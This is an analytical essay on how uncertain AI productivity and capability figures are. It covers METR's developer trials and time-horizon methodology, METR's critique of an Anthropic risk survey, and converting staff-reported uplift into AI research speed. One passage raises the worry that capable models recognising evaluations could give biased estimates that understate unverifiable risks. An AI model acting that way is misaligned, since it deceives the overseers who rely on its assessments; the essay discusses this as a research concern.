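People can misjudge a multiplier even when it describes their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

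The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed the cut had been 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts, who had read a detailed description of the study, were further off than the developers.

| Who estimated | Estimated time with AI ÷ time without | Measured ratio (1.19) ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
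| Developers, beforehand | 0.76 | 1.6 |
| Developers, afterwards | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| Machine-learning experts | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Economics experts | 0.61 | 2.0 |

All four estimates erred in the same direction, so averaging them would not have removed the error. An analyst who used the experts' figure as a middle value would have needed a range extending about a factor of 2 in each direction to include the measured result. Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may be specific to experienced people working on large, familiar projects with early-2025 tools. The gap between what people believed and what was measured matters more here, because many assumed productivity multipliers rest on this kind of self-report.

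METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers, who were new, took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and some people declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers running several AI agents at once struggled to record their time.

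Other methods probably err in the opposite direction, by overestimating the uplift. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that a coding agent reduced the time seven of its technical staff needed for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR calls this a soft upper bound on the true uplift because people choose to give an agent the tasks it is good at. Self-reports also depend on the question. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value of their output because speed and value can differ. Infobae reports that Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster, and that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

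Two biased measurements can still help set a range if the analyst knows that one is probably too low and the other is probably too high. The low figure can inform the bottom of the range and the high figure the top. The range will be wide, but the analyst can explain where each end came from.

### A survey that stopped at 50%

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tooling, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

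METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, objects that this answer is compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%. If all 16 people choose it sincerely, the survey shows that none of them thinks the replacement is more likely than not. But it can't distinguish 16 people who each put the chance at 40% from 16 who each put it at 0.1%, and surveying 1,600 people would not help. The survey therefore doesn't support "very low", even if that estimate is true.

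METR also had doubts about how Anthropic collected the answers. The survey's title and opening lines mentioned the safety level that the results would help rule out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with the five respondents who initially gave answers other than the lowest one. It said they had been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but following up only with people whose answers imply more risk can bias the result. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR faulted Anthropic for counting that missing answer as a "no".

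METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated research in a dangerous field.

METR recommends adding an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. A scale should extend at least as low as the conclusion requires, so a claim of less than one in a thousand needs an option below 0.1%. A finer scale lets respondents report what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. METR cites its developer trial as a reason to doubt that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

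### Published forecasts and what happened

On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December.

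In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and she now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She gave more weight to the underlying results than to the 12-hour estimate. The model had solved 14 of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least once.

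Cotra's January range covered only the middle 60% of her distribution, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss such a range two times in five. But the size of her miss suggests that the upper tail was too thin. If the distribution was roughly lognormal, her January figures implied about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours, and within two months her central guess was above 100 hours.

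Changes in METR's measurement also make such a forecast harder to score. Two weeks after Cotra's prediction, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited. The figure METR publishes therefore depends partly on METR's choices, and a forecast's range should allow for them.

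Other forecasters moved in the same direction in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

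These forecasters underestimated AI, but the developers in 2025 overestimated it. An analyst can't correct for both errors by moving every estimate in the same direction, so the main remedy is wider ranges. We also can't infer from these cases how often forecasts miss, since people are more likely to write about large misses than about accurate forecasts.

### Scoring estimates that never resolve

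A single forecast can rarely show whether someone is calibrated, and ten may not be enough. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 75% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting nine or ten out of ten. An expert can also reach a hit rate of exactly 90% dishonestly, by giving nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one. The interval score prevents this by adding a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the truth to the nearest end of the range, and lower scores are better. For multipliers, the analyst should measure both width and distance on the log scale.

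Most estimates of serious harm are never checked against an outcome. Jackson and colleagues contrast AI risk with floods, where insurers can compare their models with flood records. The catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and records of near misses are poor. It also takes many years of outcomes to tell two estimates apart. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% by the first estimate and 99% by the second, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

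Some factors in the chain can be checked, however. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with randomised trials of particular steps, such as a trial of how much AI helps novice hackers complete a challenge. An analyst should record the estimate before seeing the trial's result. If the estimate is far off, that is a reason to revise it and to widen the ranges the same experts gave for similar factors. A close match supports only the estimate for the factor that the trial measured.

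An analyst can run a similar check using historical incidents, by feeding past conditions into the model and comparing its output with past damage. But reported damages vary widely between sources, and a baseline without AI is getting harder to find as attackers adopt AI. Jackson and colleagues also discuss internal checks, such as whether the same factors stay most important when different experts supply the numbers, but a model can pass these and still be wrong about the world.

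### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried asking language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst, and ran them through a version of the Delphi method. For quantities with no known answer, they propose checking whether the simulated experts do well on similar questions with known answers, and whether their estimates respond sensibly to evidence. Passing both tests is necessary for the method to be usable, but doesn't prove it accurate.

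The test questions came from three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel had to estimate one AI agent's success rate after seeing the rates of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, the panel's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. Averaging the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the good results depended on knowing which agents and benchmarks were involved.

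The ranges were much worse than the central estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. The personas also added little diversity. In a replication of the cyberattack study, personas run on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after seeing each other's answers. The same persona run on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 afterward. The first-round spread and the disagreement between models are therefore better guides to uncertainty than a panel's final spread.

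An assumed multiplier is also harder to estimate than a missing benchmark score, which lies between 0% and 100% and can be compared with related scores that are known. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' estimates of probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average, but their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets, the medians from two models differed by a factor of 2.6 for the year 2300. Nobody knows yet whether the humans or the models are more accurate on such questions.

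Simulated panels are more useful for testing the questions themselves. In the cyberattack study, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay a ransom, 30%, and the average payment, $550,000. The question asked for the payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two numbers. The ambiguity was visible in their written reasoning, and clearer wording removed most of the gap with the human estimates. A simulated trial costs little and can be run before a human panel.

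Using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is also circular. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their estimates could become systematically biased. Test questions with known answers might not reveal this bias, because a model could answer them accurately and still understate risks that nobody can check.

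## Reporting how long a task a model can do

Cotra tried to forecast METR's time horizons, which combine counts of the tasks a model passes and fails with the time those tasks take humans. The counts are reliable, but the human times are a mix of measurements and estimates, and any consistent error in them carries over directly to the time horizon.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR's January 2026 test suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions that the AI gets. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average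 to two hours. People typically made about four attempts at each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used a time supplied by an expert.

The model tries each task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

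P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The steepness *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Tasks from large families get less weight, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate the fit.

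In December 2025 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% success horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for 80%. These values imply a *β* of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The two horizons are so far apart because this curve is shallow.

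A model that passes half of the tasks of a given length may not have a 50% chance of passing each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. A model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Repeating attempts at the same tasks therefore adds little information, and adding new tasks adds more.

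METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling its own data. A computer draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, refits the curve, and records the new horizon. After many repetitions, METR publishes the range of the middle 95% of the horizons as its interval.

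### Running out of hard tasks

For years these intervals extended about a factor of two in each direction. They changed shape as models approached the end of the test.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ bottom | Top ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 56 min | 28 min to 1h34m | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2h18m | 1h08m to 4h41m | 2.0 | 2.0 |
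| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2h53m | 1h21m to 6h51m | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4h49m | 1h49m to 20h25m | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged | 5h20m | 2h50m to 12h09m | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged | About 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Enlarged | At least 16h | 8.5h to 55h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

(A later table by METR puts the top for Opus 4.5 on the original suite at 21h08m, which is where the ratio of 4.4 in the previous section comes from.)

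To estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. A strong model passes most of the long tasks, which leaves few failures for locating where the curve falls. Suppose *β* is 0.6 and a model passes half of all eight-hour tasks, so its horizon is eight hours. The horizon would be 16 hours if the model passed 60% of them, 33 hours at 70%, and 81 hours at 80%. The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so ten percentage points are about three tasks, and a resample can easily omit three that the model fails.

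The steepness of the curve, *β*, is also uncertain. With 70% success at eight hours, lowering *β* from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the estimated horizon from 33 hours to about 67. The lower end of the interval is better constrained because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks that the model usually passes, and no resample will put the horizon as low as one hour. The interval therefore extends further above the estimate than below it.

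METR dismissed the original 20-hour upper limit for Opus 4.5 as probably noise. Adding more long tasks in January 2026 brought the limit down, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When Opus 4.6 came out that month, METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee (2026) quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in those months was real or a statistical artifact.

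### "At least 16 hours"

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart. It reported the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. This is better than printing a precise value, because a test with too few hard tasks can support a lower bound on a model's horizon but not a precise estimate.

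The wording "at least 16" can still mislead readers into treating 16 hours as the lower limit of the estimate. It is roughly where the suite stops being informative, and the fitted curve put the model at or beyond that point. The interval's lower limit is 8.5 hours, which about 97.5% of the resampled fits exceeded, and it is the better figure for a reader who needs a cautious low estimate. The upper limit of 55 hours is very weak evidence of a maximum. No task in the suite is that long, so the number depends on the assumed shape of the curve. It is even lower than the upper limit for Opus 4.6, a model with a shorter estimated horizon.

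Another option is to report the horizon at a success rate for which the test still has hard enough tasks. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite has plenty of headroom for measuring Mythos at 80% success. However, the 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve, and METR warns that it can fall when a model improves on the hardest tasks, because the better results flatten the whole curve. Measuring horizons at higher success rates isn't feasible for now. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

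### What the bootstrap leaves out

Resampling shows how much the horizon would change with a different sample of similar tasks. METR considers this the largest uncertainty, often a factor of two either way. But every resample uses the same human times, the same logistic curve and the same criteria for which tasks belong in the suite, so resampling doesn't show how much the horizon depends on them.

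**Human times.** In March 2026 METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four attempts reduces the factor for attempts to about 1.7. But METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for measuring strong models, so most of these tasks had no measured times to average.

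Random errors partly cancel across the suite, but not at its upper end. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times came out too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. In the model of *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), error in the human times distorts the curve's estimated steepness if measurements scatter around the true times, but not if true times scatter around an assigned value, as they might when an expert labels several different tasks "eight hours".

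METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. The other correction, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the human times, records how the horizon changes as the noise grows, and extends that trend backwards to zero noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11h59m to 7h38m. This extrapolation is fragile, because doubling the existing noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

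METR's estimates of how long tasks take depend on whom it times, which attempts it counts and how it averages them. Someone who already knows the code would be faster than the professionals METR times, who start each task without prior context, and so would a top engineer at an AI company. But METR also discards failed attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR estimates that using an arithmetic mean would raise the average times by about 25%.

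ErnestScribbler also carried the random uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, and the intervals widened by only 14%. A *systematic* error has a much larger effect, changing the horizons by a factor of 2.3 if all the times are wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another.

A model's time horizon also depends on the curve fitted to its results. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which should almost never happen under the logistic formula. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower and raises the 50% horizon. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve its results. Across the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about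 2. A curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on held-out tasks.

A Bayesian reanalysis by Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, suggests larger errors at 80%, with the published horizons off by an order of magnitude. The estimate depends heavily on whether "80%" means an 80% chance of success on a typical task or an 80% success rate across tasks that vary in difficulty. These can be very different for a model like GPT-5, which is certain to pass some tasks and certain to fail others. The 80% horizon is a stricter standard than the 50% horizon, but it isn't more reliable.

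**Task selection.** About 15% of METR's task suite is public. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because that model did so well on a handful of public problems about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate, so a few tasks can change an estimate that much. Estimates differ far more between domains, with METR's horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

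Individually, these changes mostly leave a horizon inside its published interval. But several shift it in the same direction, and METR's results for Opus 4.6 show their combined effect.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published | 11h59m |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7h38m |
| Private tasks only | 7h11m |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5h20m |
| The same, with a Weibull curve instead of a logistic one | 5h13m |
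| Bottom of the published interval | About 5h18m |

Two defensible changes cut the estimate from 12 hours to 5h20m, at the edge of the interval, so the central value looks biased. The correction for failed attempts works the other way, and if it multiplied with the others, it would bring the estimate back up to roughly 7 or 8 hours. I would read that only as a sign that 12 hours was probably too high, not as a new estimate.

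### Why the trend is firmer than any single value

METR's most quoted result is how fast the horizon grows, and that holds up much better. If *D* is the doubling time and *d* the release date, exponential growth means

log₂ *h* = *a* + *d*/*D*

If every human time is too long by a factor *c*, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and log₂ *h* rises by log₂ *c* at every date. This changes the constant *a* but not the doubling time *D*. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day doubling time METR found for models released since 2023. This is consistent with ErnestScribbler's calculations, in which doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

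The argument fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose one-hour tasks really take an hour but "eight-hour" tasks take four. Growth from one hour to eight would look like three doublings when there had been two, so the true doubling time would be 50% longer than the measured one. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this worry about 2025, because most long tasks lack measured times. Stronger people may also have attempted the harder tasks, a similar problem that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for.

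The choice of tasks and dates also matters more than the human times do. When METR enlarged its suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Exponential growth is well supported, but the estimated rate depends on the start date. On the enlarged suite, the doubling time is 196 days counting from 2019 (with older estimates filling in for the earliest models) and 89 days counting from 2024.

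Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They replaced the straight-line relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve and found that, for AI, tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted held-out results better than the baseline. Some of its horizons for GPT-4-era models fall outside METR's intervals, but the two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models. They don't dispute the exponential trend.

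Moss fitted four reasonable growth models that describe the past equally well, but their extrapolations differ strongly. METR gives an example from an AI Futures Project forecasting model, in which changing one poorly known parameter, for how growth speeds up, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### The November 2026 suite

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes new tasks that are estimated to take humans much longer, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

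Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the previous suite and falls between Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours and her revised guess of more than 100 hours.

But human times are harder to obtain for longer tasks. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on the same problem is expensive, so a suite of such tasks is likely to rely more on estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between time and difficulty is not guaranteed to stay the same beyond the range tested so far. There could be another flat stretch, where a large jump in hours reflects a small gain in ability.

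The same models did less well on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised by the results.

### The dispute over what the chart measures

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that its tasks are contrived, since a program can score them, they involve no other agents and they rarely punish mistakes. He also objects that its sample of human professionals is small and biased. Marcus and Ernest Davis had already made a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), that human time should not be used to represent difficulty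 at all.

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well overall on METR's software tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian confirm. It predicted success poorly when METR tried video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of economic tasks. Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger against a general claim about AI than against a claim about self-contained programming problems.

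METR concedes much of this. One of the original study's main authors wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He stands by the long-run slope, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length and errors in individual times hardly affect it. This answers Witkin's complaint about the sample as it applies to growth, since unusually slow professionals would raise every horizon together, but it doesn't answer his complaint about realism.

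Data from inside AI companies address that more directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so growth is visible in real work too. But their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was still below half, while the best models' time horizon on METR's suite was about a work week. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

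At 80% success the gap looks wider. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times shorter than METR-style estimates. Those estimates are projections from a broader capability index, not METR measurements, and Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. That would account for most of the difference and leave a factor of three or four attributable to messier work. Applying a benchmark horizon to work inside a company means assuming a multiplier, which on these figures could be a tenth or a fortieth.

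## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

In March 2026 Anthropic polled its technical staff on how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing the model, gives the geometric mean of their answers as about 4x. Anthropic estimated that this uplift made overall AI progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40x.

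The system card contains neither the survey question nor the formula that turns 4x into less than 2x. Anthropic explained that the second number is smaller because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, which takes computing power as well as labour, and because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. The conversion matters because a doubling is the company's safety threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that in August Anthropic still judged that it had not reached that threshold, though with less confidence than before.

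Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the median of the poll's 130 answers was also about 4x, for output on the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on regardless. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about what the question meant.

### Meanings of "productivity uplift"

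In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four meanings of "productivity uplift". The first is serial labour acceleration, where 4x means the company would be equally happy to give up AI if all its employees could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. For parallel labour acceleration, 4x means it would be equally happy to trade AI for four times as many employees with similar skills. This is worth much less than 4x serial acceleration, since four times as many people can't finish most projects in a quarter of the time.

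The third meaning, current work acceleration, is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The fourth is the fraction of work that AI does, which is hard to convert into any of the others. If AI writes 90% of the code, the company isn't necessarily ten times as productive. The fraction also depends on what one counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI was writing about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts run only once.

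Greenblatt thinks it very unlikely that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial labour acceleration of 4x. His own low-confidence guess is about 1.55x, and he believes that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he believed the 4x figure, his median forecast for the automation of coding would shorten from four years away to about 1.3 years. He mainly objects that Anthropic published a number compatible with such a drastic conclusion without explaining what it measured or how far the company believed it. Outsiders also could not check the number against their own experience, because Anthropic had not released the model.

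People can also give different answers because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five, so the engineer, who divides an eight-hour day equally between them, finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour, so the engineer finishes four of each.

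With AI, the old day's work takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67x. The new day's work would take 24 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 3x. METR calculates the uplift in value by assuming that a day's value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. That value rises from 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 2.24x. If asked how much AI helps, this engineer could honestly answer 1.67x, 2.24x, 3x or, counting only pull requests, 5x.

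The uplift in value generally lies between the uplifts on old and new tasks. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive this ordering for someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. It can fail if people misjudge where AI helps them, or use AI because they enjoy it. The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. For example, a tool that would have taken a month to write by hand may be worth only an hour of its author's time.

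Anthropic asked about projects that staff would have worked on regardless, which should exclude most of these tasks. But METR suspects that Anthropic's survey respondents think of their current tasks, which would make their answers too high.

### From uplift to progress

To convert uplift into progress, Greenblatt starts from the assumption that if employees worked *X* times as fast and also had *X* times as much computing power for experiments, research would go *X* times as fast. He then divides the credit between the two inputs:

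research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, a serial labour acceleration of 4x makes research 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast. But research into better algorithms accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress by Greenblatt's estimate. The other third comes from larger training runs, which don't grow any faster because the staff are more productive. The full conversion is therefore

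progress = 2/3 × uplift^0.55 + 1/3

and 4x becomes about 1.76x, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75x. His own guess of 1.55x becomes about 1.18x. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Exponent | Progress at 1.55x uplift | Progress at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09x | 1.34x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.18x | 1.76x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 1.24x | 2.09x | 3.7x |

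An exponent below 1 makes research speed less uncertain than uplift. If the uplift could be twice or half the estimate, then at an exponent of 0.55 research speed could be higher or lower by a factor of only 1.46. In the last column, the same exponent turns a modest disagreement about progress into a large one about the uplift needed to double it.

This helps explain why Greenblatt estimates the required uplift at about 5x and Anthropic at about 40x. (Greenblatt says the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x.) In Greenblatt's formula, a 40x uplift would double progress if the exponent were about 0.25, slightly below the range he considers plausible. With that exponent, a 4x uplift would speed up progress by only about 1.3x. This reconstruction is rough at best, because Anthropic may have used a different formula and Greenblatt intends his only for increases below about 30x.

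Alternatively, the 4x in the poll may not have been a serial labour acceleration. If staff answer 4x when the serial figure is 1.55x, a future poll result of 40x might also correspond to a much smaller serial acceleration, and Anthropic's statement could be compatible with Greenblatt's formula. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether the disagreement is about the exponent or about what the survey answers mean.

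The two-thirds share is another assumed multiplier. Doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of 7.4x if algorithms account for half of progress, and 3.5x if they account for all of it. The formula also describes the speed of progress at one moment. It leaves out diminishing returns, which would make a doubled pace harder to sustain as researchers use up the easier ideas.

Anthropic also tried to measure the acceleration from benchmark results instead of productivity. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into a single capability score, plotted its best models' scores over time, and divided the recent slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, so its score was very uncertain.

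This method needs no exponent, but it requires someone to judge how much of the acceleration AI caused. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it acknowledged that it could not publish the details. It also argued that if AI had caused the acceleration, earlier models would have been responsible. Greenblatt calls this argument backwards, because if weaker models had sped up research that much, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

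Anthropic relied mostly on its experience that Mythos Preview wasn't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises a similar argument about an earlier model because research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

An analyst who distrusts surveys can start from a measure of output, such as how much code engineers merge. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

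Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what an eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, by which he means serial labour acceleration. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that they divide their time to produce the most research, and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest version, called a Cobb-Douglas model, research output is the square root of code times other work. Other work stays the same, so if *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI,

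uplift = *M*^*β* = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This version fixes how easily code can replace other research work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, and the higher the value, the more easily one can replace the other. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tried several and worked out what else would have to be true in each case for code output to rise eightfold.

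| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

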